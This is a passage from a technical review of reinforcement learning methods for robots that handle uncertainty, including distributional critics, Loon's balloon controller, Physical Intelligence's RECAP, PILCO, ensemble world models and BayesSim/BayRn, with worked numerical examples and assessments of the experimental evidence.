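*Robust Unmanned Surface Vehicle Navigation with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, McConnell and Englot, 2023) sets the level by the distance to the nearest obstacle. The comparison includes this rule and the one by Liu and colleagues. The table gives success rates for the drone and for the boat in its hardest setting, which has 10 obstacles and 8 hidden vortices.

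| Training | Rule when deployed | Boat | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | best fixed level | 73.3% | 70.2% |
| standard | spread of returns | 65.3% | 68.7% |
| standard | distance | 74.0% | 63.3% |
| varied weights | best fixed level | 82.7% | 84.0% |
| varied weights | spread of returns | 72.0% | 84.0% |
| varied weights | distance | 80.0% | 75.7% |
| varied weights | worst-case weights | 86.7% | 84.3% |

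Most of the improvement came from the training, which added about 9 points for the boat and 14 for the drone. The worst-case weights added 4 points for the boat and 0.3 for the drone. The boat figures are averages over three sets of 50 layouts, with standard deviations of up to 10 points, so the 4-point gain is uncertain.

The two older adaptive rules did not clearly beat a well-chosen fixed level in any of these comparisons. The fixed levels had an advantage, since the table shows whichever one did best. But for the boat with standard training, the best fixed level was the risk-neutral one, and strong caution (level 0.25) had a success rate of only 17.3 per cent. Zhang, Chang and colleagues state that they tested only in simulation, so the worst-case weights have no hardware result.

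### Chance, ignorance and a confident critic

Liu and colleagues' rule depends on the assumption that a wide return distribution marks a dangerous place. This is reasonable when the danger comes from randomness that the critic has learned to predict. For example, if obstacles often lie between the laser beams during training, similar sensor readings are followed by both safe flights and crashes, so the critic predicts a wider distribution.

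This approach fails when the simulator leaves out a hazard. If the simulated robot never tips over on the ramp, V is zero and the drone rule sets a level near 1, even on a real ramp that is wet but produces the same sensor readings as the simulated one. The worst-case weights do not help either, because every weighting of identical quantiles gives the same value.

The Go2 experiment shows how hard it is to test for this. In simulation, Zhang, Corcodel and Zhao pushed the robot with forces of 20 to 100 newtons and found that the coefficient of variation rose with each push and then declined. It was also high while the robot was standing up, which they attribute to the robot having practiced that movement less. But the high value could equally reflect the real chance of falling. They also ran the test in the same simulator that they used to train the critic. The critic uses inputs that only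 the simulator can supply, such as joint friction, so it could not serve as a warning system on the physical robot without changes.

Schubert and colleagues' novelty signal is closer to a measure of ignorance, but it doesn't account for familiar dangers. After many runs over the ramp, u might be 0.2, which gives a level of 0.82. The robot chooses policy A at any level above 0.625, so it would accept a known 5 per cent chance of tipping over. The novelty must also affect what the robot senses. In the simulated walking tests, the agent did not observe friction or mass directly, so it could notice a change in them only through its own motion, perhaps after it had begun to slip.

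*DRL-ORA* (2023) adjusts caution using an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. On Liu and colleagues' simulated drone task, it had a higher average test score than a distributional agent without this adaptation. *UPPS-RL* (Yang, 2025) instead trains a separate network to predict danger, such as excessive tilt, collisions and stumbles, and uses the prediction to set a simulated Go2's caution. This avoids treating every wide return distribution as a hazard, but the danger network is also trained in a simulator, and its predictions can be just as wrong for a floor missing from its training.

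A more direct test would put a physical robot on surfaces outside its training range and check whether the signal rises before the robot fails. Brunner and colleagues came close when they taped over ANYmal's front camera and the robot would not walk forward. But the missing camera data appeared as a gap in the robot's map, and a wet floor would not.

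## Return distributions used for better learning rather than for caution

Some systems deployed in the physical world learn a return distribution and then act only on its mean. Loon, an Alphabet company that provided internet access from balloons, steered them through the stratosphere this way. The robotics company Physical Intelligence has done the same with robot arms that fold laundry and make espresso.

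Results from the robots described so far conflict on whether a distributional critic is better than one that predicts the mean directly when only the mean matters in the end. Switching to a risk-neutral distributional critic came with a 12-point gain in the grasping trial, but with no gain in simulation for ANYmal or for the Go2 on its hind legs.

### Predicting returns in bins

Loon's critic predicts quantiles, like the critic in the grasping trial. Physical Intelligence uses the older design from 2017, in which the critic assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of returns, or bins. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also used a binned critic to train its small humanoid robots.

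A binned critic gives a probability to each bin of possible returns, much as an image classifier gives one to each possible label. To train it with the distributional Bellman equation, the algorithm takes the probabilities predicted for the next step, multiplies each bin's return by γ and adds the reward. The resulting returns rarely land exactly on a bin, so the algorithm splits each one's probability between the two nearest bins.

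Suppose the bins are 0.5 apart, the critic is certain that the return from the next step is 1, the reward is −0.1 and γ = 0.9. The new return is 0.8. The algorithm gives a probability of 0.6 to the bin at 1 and 0.4 to the bin at 0.5, which keeps the mean at 0.8. Training then lowers the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers:

L = −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ

Here qᵢ is the target probability of bin i and pᵢ is the critic's prediction.

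The split preserves the mean but adds spread. In the example, the return was certain, yet the target has a standard deviation of about 0.24. A risk-neutral agent can ignore the added spread, but a cautious one could treat it as real risk. Narrower bins reduce the spread.

### Where the distribution changes nothing

*A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Castro and Bellemare, 2019) proves that in many settings a distributional agent behaves exactly like an ordinary one. These include many settings where the critic is a table with a separate entry for each state and action, and many where it is a linear function of fixed features.

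The table case is easy to follow for bins. After each observation, the agent moves the stored probabilities a small fraction η of the way towards the target:

new p = (1 − η) × old p + η × target q

The mean of a mixture is the mixture of the means, so the stored mean moves by the same fraction:

new Q = (1 − η) × old Q + η × (mean of q)

This is the ordinary Q-learning update. If the stored mean is 5, the target's mean is 7.5 and η = 0.1, both agents end up at 5.25. Two agents that start with the same means therefore choose the same action, and if they see the same outcome, their means still agree afterwards. The distributional agent has learned more about the returns, but nothing in its behaviour depends on it. (The argument requires every return to lie within the range of the bins.)

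Lyle and colleagues also found that distributional learning can hurt performance when the two agents behave differently. The five-quantile critic that missed policy A's crashes on the ramp illustrates this. It estimates A's mean return as 10 instead of 7.5, so a risk-neutral agent would wrongly choose A over a policy that always returned 8.

### What a neural network might gain

The table argument fails for a neural network because the same weights produce the predictions for every state. An update after a crash on the ramp also changes the network's predictions for other states, and the loss determines how they change. Most explanations of why learning return distributions helps start from this difference between tables and networks.

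One explanation is that predicting the distribution forces the network to learn better features. Policy A has a mean return of 7.5 from the start of the ramp, while from another place the robot might always get exactly 7.5. An ordinary critic should output the same number for both, so training doesn't require it to tell them apart. A distributional critic must output a different distribution for each, which requires detecting whatever makes the ramp dangerous. Those features may become useful later in training, when the policy has changed and the two places no longer have the same mean.

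Another explanation concerns the size of the training signal. With a squared-error loss of (v − z)²/2, where v is the predicted return and z is the observed return, the slope is v − z. If the critic predicts 7.5 and then observes a crash with a return of −40, the slope is 47.5. If a crash had a return of −4,000 instead, the correct mean would be −190.5 and the slope after a crash would be about 3,800. One rare crash could then disturb the predictions for many other states.

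A binned critic turns a score xᵢ for each bin into a probability, and the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to that score is

∂L/∂xᵢ = pᵢ − qᵢ

The slope for each bin always lies between −1 and 1. When the critic gives the crash a probability of 0.05 and a crash occurs, the slope for the crash bin is −0.95, whether the crash costs 40 or 4,000. The slope in quantile regression is also bounded, since its size for each observation is either τ or 1 − τ.

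The second explanation doesn't require a return distribution. An engineer can take an ordinary target, such as the reward plus the discounted mean for the next step, and split it between two bins. A target of 0.8 gives the same probabilities as before, 0.6 and 0.4. The critic then trains as a classifier, but its bins no longer describe the chance of a crash later in the episode. *Stop Regressing* (2024) studies critics trained by classification, with experiments that include Atari games, chess and robotic manipulation. Separating the two explanations on a robot would require comparing three critics: an ordinary one, one that classifies averages, and a fully distributional one.

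Bellemare and colleagues described part of their own evidence that the distribution matters as anecdotal. Their Atari scores were very good, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether learning the distribution was the cause.

The benefit may also depend on how the robot uses its critic. QT-Opt and Loon's controller take the action that the critic scores highest, so an error in the critic can directly cause a wrong action. In PPO, the critic only helps to judge actions that the robot has already tried, and the sampled rewards supply much of the information. This could explain why performance improved in the grasping trial but not for ANYmal and the Go2, although the tasks and networks also differed.

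### Steering a balloon by changing its height

Loon's balloons could not propel themselves sideways. They used a pump to change the weight of the air they carried, which made them rise or sink into winds blowing in other directions. Their task was to stay within 50 km of a fixed point on the ground.

*Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Loon's chief technology officer (Candido, 2020), explains why this is hard. A balloon measures the wind only where it is and where it has just been, and weather forecasts for other heights can be wrong. The controller can tell the balloon to rise, sink or stay at the same height, but it has to plan so far ahead that there are about 3⁹⁶⁰ possible sequences of decisions. The pump runs on solar power, so a balloon that uses too much of its battery early in the night may be unable to manoeuvre before dawn.

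In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) trained a network in simulation to make these decisions. Reading notes by tkukurin (2020), *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric looney tunes using RL*, describe the paper's main design choices. The balloon receives a reward of 1 while it is within 50 km of its station and less as it drifts further away, with an adjustment for power use. The critic has seven layers of 600 units and learns by quantile regression.

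### Training for forecasts that are wrong

Loon's roughly ten years of data were not enough to train a controller that behaves very differently from the old one, because a balloon flown at different altitudes ends up in places where no earlier balloon measured the wind. The researchers built simulated winds from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather around the world, and added random noise to them. Candido writes that the controller learned from tens of millions of simulated flight hours.

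The noise matters because it creates forecast errors. If the simulated forecasts were always right, the controller would learn to rely on them completely. It would have no incentive to search for a better wind or keep a margin in case a forecast is wrong.

This is a form of domain randomisation, but the controller also receives an estimate of how wrong the forecast may be. A Gaussian process combines the forecast, which serves as its prior mean, with the balloon's measurements. Each measurement corrects the forecast most strongly at heights where the kernel implies similar errors.

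Suppose the forecast at the balloon's height is 6 metres per second towards the east, but the balloon measures 10. The error is 4. At another height, the forecast is 3 metres per second. If the errors at the two heights have a correlation of 0.9, and the measurement is exact, the corrected estimate there is

3 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6 metres per second

The estimate is only 3.4 at a more distant height with the same forecast and a correlation of 0.1. The measurement also removes most of the uncertainty at the first height but hardly any at the second, as with the stride lengths earlier.

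The network receives both the estimated winds and their uncertainty, arranged by height relative to the balloon. The system therefore represents uncertainty about the wind with the Gaussian process and the distribution of possible returns with the critic's quantiles.

A risk-neutral controller can still use the uncertainty. It may learn to briefly visit a height where the wind is uncertain, because a measurement there improves the estimates for nearby heights and therefore later decisions. It can learn this by maximising the mean return, provided that the simulated winds and forecasts differ in realistic ways.

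According to Candido, the system relied on a separate "safety assurance layer" around the learned network to keep its flying within safe limits. tkukurin adds that scripted behaviours and engineers sometimes took over to return the system to its initial configuration. A flight without an accident is therefore weak evidence that the network would have been safe on its own.

### Thirty-nine days over the Pacific

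The first flight test took place over Peru in July 2019. One balloon used an early version of the learned controller, and another nearby used StationSeeker, which Loon's engineers had designed by hand. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to a device on the ground throughout the test. With only one balloon per controller, however, the difference could have been due to favorable winds.

In the second, much larger test, a later version named Perciatelli44 steered a group of balloons near the equator for almost 3,000 flight hours over 39 days, equivalent to about three balloons flying the whole time. Loon chose a location where StationSeeker already performed very well, so it was hard to beat. The table uses the figures in tkukurin's notes.

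| Measure | Perciatelli44 | StationSeeker |
|---|---|---|
| Time within 50 km | 79% | 72% |
| Power used within 50 km | 29 W | 33 W |
| Power used between 50 and 100 km | 55 W | 39 W |
| Time taken to return within 50 km | 3.3 hours | 5.0 hours |

The learned controller cut the time out of range from 28 to 21 per cent. For a balloon that provides an internet connection, that could mean fewer or shorter interruptions.

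Perciatelli44 also used different tactics from StationSeeker, which headed for the centre of the area, often drifted past it and had to turn back. Perciatelli44 stayed near the edge if it could remain in range there with less effort, and it used more power to return after leaving the area.

Candido writes that the learned controller kept balloons in range more often while using less power. The controller mainly changed the timing of power use, and the figures in the table suggest that it saved very little overall. If the power use between 50 and 100 km applied to all the time out of range, the average would be 34.5 watts for Perciatelli44 and 34.7 for StationSeeker.

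The 3,000 hours also contain much less information than 3,000 independent trials would, because the same wind can hold a balloon in place for many hours and affects neighbouring balloons too. The result is still far stronger than the one from Peru, since the test covered several balloons and more than a month of changing weather.

*Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a much lower figure for Loon's controller, about 55 per cent of the time within 50 km. That figure may come from simulation. tkukurin notes that the simulated evaluation deliberately included a high proportion of difficult conditions, and that the controller did better in real flight. If so, the Pacific figure of 79 per cent does not show how well the controller would handle difficult winds.

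### How much did Loon's quantiles contribute?

The Pacific test compared two complete controllers, and Perciatelli44 differed from StationSeeker in its training data, planning and use of a neural network as well as in its critic. The Gaussian process is less likely to have caused the improvement, because Candido says Loon's conventional system also used Gaussian processes.

Bellemare, Candido and colleagues also varied the reward parameters, but this does not isolate the critic's effect either. The right test would be to train the same network on the same winds twice, once with a critic that predicts quantiles of the return and once with one that predicts only the mean.

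An open simulator makes such a test possible. Greaves and Castro (2022) released it in *The Balloon Learning Environment*, along with Perciatelli44, StationSeeker and several agents that other researchers can train. These include a DQN agent, which predicts only the mean return, and a quantile agent. The Balloon Learning Environment's *Getting Started* documentation describes the DQN agent as simple and "not a strong baseline", while the quantile agent has the same architecture as Perciatelli44. A better score for the quantile agent could therefore come from its architecture, its settings or its critic.

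Beating StationSeeker also doesn't show that reinforcement learning is the best approach. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (2025) addresses the same task with a planning method that uses a model to optimise the balloon's movements during the flight. Loon closed in 2021, so any new flight comparison would need other balloons.

### Robot arms that learn from their own attempts

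*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence used a binned critic to improve a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Such a model usually learns by imitating people who operate the robot remotely, so it copies their slow or clumsy movements as well as their good ones.

Their method, RECAP, adds reinforcement learning. The robot first attempts a task many times, and a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. An expert may also take over partway through an attempt to correct a mistake. The researchers then train the critic on all the data for that task, use it to judge each recorded action, and retrain the policy with those judgements as an extra input. They can repeat this process any number of times.

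The reward is −1 for each step, with a large extra penalty if the attempt fails. For a successful attempt, the return is therefore minus the number of steps remaining. The researchers use the longest episode for each task to rescale its returns to between −1 and 0, so that one critic can handle tasks of different lengths.

The critic divides this range into 201 bins. Each bin covers about one second if the bins are evenly spaced and the longest episode lasts 200 seconds. Each attempt has already ended, so the algorithm looks up the actual return from each moment onward, puts it in one bin and trains the critic to predict that bin. The critics described earlier in this section use the Bellman equation instead.

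Suppose a robot is halfway through folding a shirt. It will finish in 60 seconds with probability 0.8 and fail with probability 0.2. With a limit of 200 seconds, a success is worth −0.3 and a failure about −1. The critic should put most of its probability in two separate groups of bins, but RECAP uses only the mean, −0.44.

The spread of the return distribution would be a poor measure of danger in any case, because the critic learns from a mixture of human demonstrations, earlier policies and the latest policy. A wide distribution may mean that the shirt is in an awkward position, or only that some of the recorded operators worked slowly.

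### Turning the mean into an instruction

RECAP judges an action by how the predicted mean changes over the next N steps:

A = rₜ + … + rₜ₊N₋₁ + V(oₜ₊N) − V(oₜ)

where o is what the robot observes, and N = 50 when the model learns from its own attempts. The robot receives commands 50 times a second, so this is about one second. If the robot straightens the collar during that second and lowers the chance of failure from 0.2 to 0.15, the value rises from −0.44 to about −0.40. After subtracting 0.005 for the time spent, the advantage is about 0.034.

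The policy receives the advantage only as a text label, "Advantage: positive" if it is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. For most tasks, the researchers set the threshold so that about 40 per cent of the robot's own data count as positive. They always label human corrections as positive. The policy trains on both good and bad actions and learns which kind goes with each label. When the robot is working, the researchers give the policy the positive label.

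Bayes' rule explains why this improves the policy. Suppose that in the recorded data, the robot picks up a shirt by the collar 30 per cent of the time and by the sleeve 70 per cent of the time. The label is positive for 60 per cent of the collar grasps and 20 per cent of the sleeve grasps. Given a positive label, the probability of a collar grasp is

0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.56

The positive label therefore raises the share of collar grasps from 30 to 56 per cent. During training, Amin and colleagues leave out the label 30 per cent of the time, so the model also learns how the robot behaves without it. They can then exaggerate the label's effect. Doubling the label's strength would raise the share to 79 per cent, but they warn that strong settings can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

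Reducing the advantage to two labels discards the size of rare failures. A quick tug might gain 0.02 in 95 per cent of cases and lose 0.6 in the other 5 per cent, when it ruins the fold. Its average advantage is −0.011, so a risk-neutral robot should avoid it. But if the damage shows within a second and the threshold is 0.01, 95 per cent of the recorded tugs get a positive label. A steadier movement with an advantage of 0 gets a negative one, so the policy would learn to prefer the tug.

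If the damage shows only later, the critic's value after one second should already include the risk, and all the tugs get a negative label. The method can therefore handle a rare failure that the critic predicts, but may underrate a sudden one. PPO does not have this problem, because it keeps the size of each loss.

The same critic could support more cautious labels. At level 0.2, the CVaR is −1 before the robot straightens the collar, because the worst fifth of outcomes are all failures, and about −0.82 afterwards. This change is more than four times the change in the mean, so CVaR-based labels would reward the robot more for preventing a failure than for saving time. RECAP already predicts the distribution needed for this, but does not use it.

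### What Physical Intelligence measured

All the results come from the company's own tests on physical two-armed robots. Human raters judged each attempt, and every task had a time limit. The main measures were success rate and throughput, the number of successes per hour.

The fairest baseline is the model after it had learned from demonstrations but before it practised the task itself. Compared with that model, RECAP more than doubled throughput on espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90 per cent on every task except varied laundry, which the company measured on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items.

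The doubling in throughput must come largely from speed. If failures dropped from 20 to 10 per cent, successes would rise from 80 to 90 per cent, which would increase throughput by only one eighth, so the robot would also have to work about 1.8 times as fast to double it.

Time limits also make the failure rate harder to interpret. An espresso attempt succeeds only if the robot finishes within 200 seconds without a critical mistake, such as spilling the coffee. Box assembly has a 600-second limit, and most failures occurred because the robot ran out of time. A faster robot can therefore have a lower failure rate even if it makes as many mistakes.

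A stricter test on a single orange T-shirt gives better evidence that RECAP can remove a particular error. The researchers laid the shirt out in a way that often led the earlier model to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of practice, each with 600 attempts and no human corrections, the robot folded it correctly 97 per cent of the time. The test does not show how the robot would do with shirts laid out differently.

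Progress was less smooth for boxes. Each of two rounds used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human corrections. Throughput fell after the first round, then rose to about twice its original level after the second.

The company also had its robots make espresso for 13 hours, fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and assemble boxes that a factory used for packaging. These demonstrations are longer and more realistic than most in robotics, but to judge reliability, one would also need to know how many drinks, garments and boxes the robots attempted and how many went wrong.

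### Separating the bins from the rest of RECAP

RECAP gives the model new data from the robot, a critic, a new way of training the policy and, for some tasks, human corrections. The corrections cannot explain all of the improvement, because throughput on the easier laundry task, with T-shirts and shorts, rose by 50 per cent over two rounds in which the robot practised alone.

Amin and colleagues also trained the policy on the same robot data with two other methods, a version of PPO and advantage-weighted regression, which imitates good actions more strongly than bad ones. Both had much lower throughput than RECAP. This is good evidence that the positive and negative labels help, at least on the T-shirts and shorts used in the comparison. It does not test the bins, because the comparison changes how the policy uses the critic's estimates, not how the critic represents returns.

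The argument about extreme training signals is fairly weak here. All returns lie between −1 and 0, so an ordinary critic restricted to that range would never have an error larger than 1. Other explanations remain plausible. The critic began as a language model, which learned to predict the next word by classification, so a classification loss may suit it better than squared error. The bins also let the critic represent success and failure separately instead of averaging them into one number.

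Amin and colleagues call their critic "simple and highly reliable", but they are comparing its use of completed attempts with methods that estimate each action's value from older data. Training a version of RECAP on the same attempts, with a critic that predicts only the mean, would show whether the 201 bins matter. Each version would need enough hardware trials to reveal a difference that may be small.

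## Learning how the robot moves, with a measure of doubt

The critics described so far predict how well an attempt will turn out. A robot can also learn a model of its own dynamics and practise inside it. This practice uses no hardware time, but the model can be wrong, especially when it was trained on little data. Bayesian methods therefore keep an exact or approximate posterior over the dynamics and use it while improving the policy.

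### How a policy exploits its model

Suppose an engineer uses a learned model to compare 100 candidate policies, all of which would earn a return of 5 on the real robot. If the model's predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2, the highest predicted return will be about 10. With 10,000 candidates, it will be nearly 13. The search selects the policy whose return the model overestimates most, and this overestimate tends to grow as the search considers more candidates.

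Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, attribute such errors to choosing a single function when many different ones fit a small set of recorded movements. That function's long-term predictions often leave the range of the data and become essentially arbitrary, but nothing in the model indicates this.

Averaging a policy's return over all the plausible models makes the search much less likely to exploit any one of them. If a policy earns 10 under one of ten equally likely models and 2 under the other nine, its average is 2.8. A policy that earns 5 under all ten is therefore the better choice, although a search using only the favourable model would have rejected it.

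### PILCO

Deisenroth and Rasmussen introduced PILCO (Probabilistic Inference for Learning Control) in 2011. It first sends random commands to the robot and records what happens. It then fits a model to the recordings and improves the policy inside the model until further changes no longer help. Next, it runs the improved policy on the robot once and adds the new data to the recordings. It repeats this cycle until the robot can do the task.

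The model is a Gaussian process. Its input is the state and the command, and its output is the change in state:

Δₜ = xₜ₊₁ − xₜ

PILCO predicts the change in state, so a Gaussian process with a prior mean of zero predicts that nothing moves when it has no nearby data. *On Policy Learning Robust to Irreversible Events* (2019), which applies PILCO to moving an object within a robot hand, describes a model that predicts the next state directly. With the same prior mean, its predictions would drift towards a state of zero far from the data, which may be an implausible state for the object.

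To judge a policy, PILCO has to predict many steps ahead. After one step, the state is already uncertain, so the next prediction starts from a distribution. PILCO approximates the result by a Gaussian at every step, with the variance

Σₜ₊₁ = Σₜ + Σ_Δ + cov(xₜ, Δₜ) + cov(Δₜ, xₜ)

Here Σₜ is the uncertainty about the current state and Σ_Δ is the uncertainty about the change. The covariances between the state and the change show whether an error in the state leads to further movement in the same direction or gets corrected.

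Suppose a model of a pole balanced on its end adds fresh uncertainty with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the pole's angle at each step. Without good control, any error in the angle grows by 20 per cent per step, and the standard deviation reaches 0.34 after five steps. With a controller that shrinks errors by 20 per cent per step, it reaches only 0.16. The model therefore predicts less uncertainty for a policy that corrects its errors, without needing a separate reward for doing so.

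Deisenroth and colleagues compare two ways of computing the Gaussian. Moment matching computes the exact mean and variance of the next state when the input is Gaussian. Approximating the model with a straight line around the current mean takes less computation, but it can give a distribution that is too narrow.

### Improving the policy by calculus

PILCO minimises the expected cost summed over the predicted steps. Since every prediction is a formula, PILCO can differentiate the whole chain. If Eₜ is the expected cost at step t, and θ stands for the policy's parameters, then

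dEₜ/dθ = (∂Eₜ/∂μₜ)(dμₜ/dθ) + (∂Eₜ/∂Σₜ)(dΣₜ/dθ)

Changing the policy affects the cost by moving the predicted mean μₜ and by widening or narrowing the spread Σₜ. Both depend on the mean and spread one step earlier, so PILCO applies the chain rule back to the first step. This gives the direction of improvement without the noise in PPO's sample-based estimates, so standard optimisers can work quickly.

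This does not make PILCO cautious, because it minimises the average cost, which uncertainty can lower as well as raise. For example, the cost 1 − exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance from the target, levels off at large distances. If the predicted state is exactly on target, adding a standard deviation of 1 raises the expected cost from 0 to 0.29. If the predicted state is 3 units away, adding a standard deviation of 2 lowers the expected cost from 0.99 to 0.82, because the robot might get closer by luck. PILCO therefore tends to try actions with uncertain outcomes while it is doing badly and to avoid them once it is close to success. Deisenroth and colleagues call this a natural trade-off between exploring and exploiting.

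The best-known test of PILCO used a physical cart-pole, a cart on a rail with a pendulum hanging from it. The cart has to swing the pendulum upright and keep it balanced. Deisenroth and Rasmussen reported that PILCO learned this from 17.5 seconds of experience on the machine, starting without a model of the physics. Deisenroth and colleagues write that many reinforcement learning methods need thousands of trials even for fairly simple tasks. The test shows how little data PILCO needs, but it gives no estimate of how often the finished controller would drop the pendulum.

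PILCO treats uncertainty about the model as noise drawn independently at each step. But if a rail has more friction than expected, the error goes in the same direction every time. Over 25 steps with an error of 0.1 each, independent errors add up to a standard deviation of 0.5, while a constant error adds up to 2.5. PILCO can therefore be overconfident about distant steps even when its one-step uncertainty is correct.

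### From Gaussian processes to ensembles

An exact Gaussian process has to build and invert a table of the correlations between every pair of data points. The table is small for a pendulum and a few seconds of data. A walking robot that records its state 50 times a second produces 180,000 points in an hour, so the table has about 32 billion entries and takes up roughly 260 gigabytes. PILCO's squared-exponential kernel also assumes that similar states and commands lead to similar changes, which poorly describes a foot hitting the ground.

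Neural networks handle this amount of data much better, but a single network has the same problem as the single function described above. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots*, credit a 2018 method by Chua and colleagues with pioneering ensembles of networks for this purpose. Each network in the ensemble predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The average of the predicted variances estimates the chance variation, and the variance of the predicted means estimates the ignorance.

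By construction, a Gaussian process returns to its prior variance far from its data. The switch to ensembles gave up this guarantee, and Charpentier and colleagues warned that ensembles lack it.

### Walking from recorded data

Li and colleagues used an ensemble to train policies for two physical robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. They worked offline with a fixed dataset, so they could not run the robot to check a doubtful prediction. An error in the model therefore persists throughout training, which gives the policy many chances to learn to exploit it.

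The model, RWM-U, takes in the last 32 states and commands and predicts the next state. During training, it predicts eight steps ahead from its own outputs, so its earlier errors affect its later predictions and training has to account for them. To train the policy, 4,096 imagined robots start from recorded states and each run for 100 time steps, or two seconds of walking. PPO then updates the policy, and the cycle repeats.

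The model has five output heads, small networks that each predict the next state, on top of one shared network. Their disagreement u reduces the reward:

r̃ = r − λu

The weight λ sets how much reward the policy loses for relying on uncertain predictions. The paper defines u as the variance between the heads. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) found that the released code uses the standard deviation instead, and the first author confirmed that this was intended. Either way, u measures disagreement about the robot's state, so λ must also convert it into units of reward.

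Suppose the imagined robot can try a fast stride that hardly appears in the data, use a familiar trot, or stand still:

| Option | r | u | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast stride | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.32 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| familiar trot | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| standing still | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The smallest weight favours the fast stride, the middle one the trot and the largest one standing still. Li and colleagues observed a similar pattern, in which policies trained with a small penalty did well in imagination but were unreliable on the true dynamics, while a large penalty often left the robot standing in place or making minor, ineffective movements. They tried weights of 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0 on both physical robots, described the outcomes in words, and chose 1.0.

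Like the Wang measure for a bell-shaped return distribution, the formula subtracts a multiple of a standard deviation from a mean. In RWM-U, however, the standard deviation reflects the model's uncertainty about the next state rather than chance variation in the return. A fall that the model predicts with confidence has a low u, so only the ordinary reward discourages it. The penalty keeps the policy close to movements like the recorded ones, which may not have been safe.

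### What the walking experiments measured

In simulation, Li and colleagues tested their method on a reaching task for a robot arm and walking tasks for both legged robots. They used four kinds of recorded data, from random movements to the output of a fully trained policy. The most informative baseline has the same kind of world model and PPO training, but no penalty. On the walking tasks, methods without an uncertainty estimate led to collisions and falls, and the penalised version earned higher rewards. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty helps, although the score is a reward, not a count of falls.

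For the hardware work, ANYmal D collected about an hour of real walking data by following random velocity commands inside a rectangular boundary, with little human help. A good policy already controlled the robot, so the data contain no falls or collisions. The method therefore started with a robot that could already walk, whereas PILCO learned to balance the cart's pole from scratch.

The real recordings also lack contact labels, which mark when a foot or knee touches something. The reward depends on these contacts, and training was not fully stable without the labels. Li and colleagues added simulated data, which has these labels. They then compared policies on ANYmal D whose world models were trained on different mixtures of real and simulated data. They report that including real data gave robust policies that did better than a standard PPO policy trained only in a simulator.

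This is a useful hardware comparison, but Li and colleagues do not give the number of trials. The improvement also combines the benefits of real data and the penalty. To isolate the penalty's effect on hardware, one would train two policies from the same mixture, one with λ = 0 and one with λ = 1, and count their falls over the same ground.

The method also needs a lot of data. The main experiments used 6 million transitions, which is over 33 hours of walking at 50 time steps a second, though a team can reuse recordings it already has. *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World* (2023) relaxes the offline restriction by first training a model on data recorded from a real robot, then improving it with new data that the robot collects as it acts. The new data can correct errors in the model that the penalty could only help the robot avoid.

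### Letting real trials choose the simulator's settings

Engineers who already have a simulator may not need to learn the dynamics from scratch. They can keep its equations and treat only its settings, such as friction or the mass of a tool, as uncertain. Fixed domain randomisation draws these settings from ranges chosen without data from the real robot. BayesSim and BayRn use real trials to update the distribution over the settings.

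Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019) developed BayesSim to infer a simulator's settings from recorded movements. It runs the simulator many times with different settings and trains a network to predict which settings produced a given movement. The network outputs a probability distribution, since several settings can produce similar movements. When engineers feed in a movement of the real robot, they get an approximate posterior over the settings. They don't have to calculate how probable a movement is under given settings, which would be very hard for most simulators.

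Suppose the friction coefficient of a robot's floor is 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0, with each value equally likely at first. The robot brakes from a fixed speed, and the distance it slides has a probability of 0.02, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.02 under the four values. The posterior probabilities are then 0.05, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05. If a policy is trained in simulation on friction values drawn from this posterior, 90 per cent of the practice uses the two middle values, compared with 50 per cent under the original equal probabilities.

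Training on a narrower distribution can make the robot more reliable on the floor where the engineers tested it but less robust elsewhere. If the robot later moves to a polished floor with a friction coefficient of 0.4, its policy will have trained on such floors in only one episode out of twenty.

*Data-Efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (Muratore, Eilers and colleagues, 2021) presents BayRn, which tunes the distribution of simulator settings instead of trying to find the true settings. For a given distribution, such as friction with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, BayRn trains a policy in simulation and measures its return on the real robot. After several rounds, a Gaussian process predicts the real return for untried distributions. BayRn then chooses the next distribution by balancing a high predicted return against how much it could learn from a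 trial. Muratore and colleagues tested it on physical machines, including a robot arm that swings a ball into a cup.

BayRn can work even when no setting of the simulator matches reality. If the simulator leaves out the delay in the motors, for example, an unrealistically high friction might produce a gentler policy that copes with the delay. BayesSim would estimate the friction that best explains the data, whereas BayRn selects the friction only by the return of the resulting policy. However, BayRn needs a full training run for every data point.

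BayRn also depends on how well a few trials measure the return. If those trials miss a rare fall, the Gaussian process is given too high a return for that choice and could move the next round towards it.

### A belief that changes during the task

In all the methods so far, the robot learns only before it starts the job or between attempts. But some unknowns, such as what a person working next to the robot is about to do, become clear only during the task. To handle these, the robot can keep a belief, which is a probability distribution over the unknowns, update it after each observation, and use it to plan.

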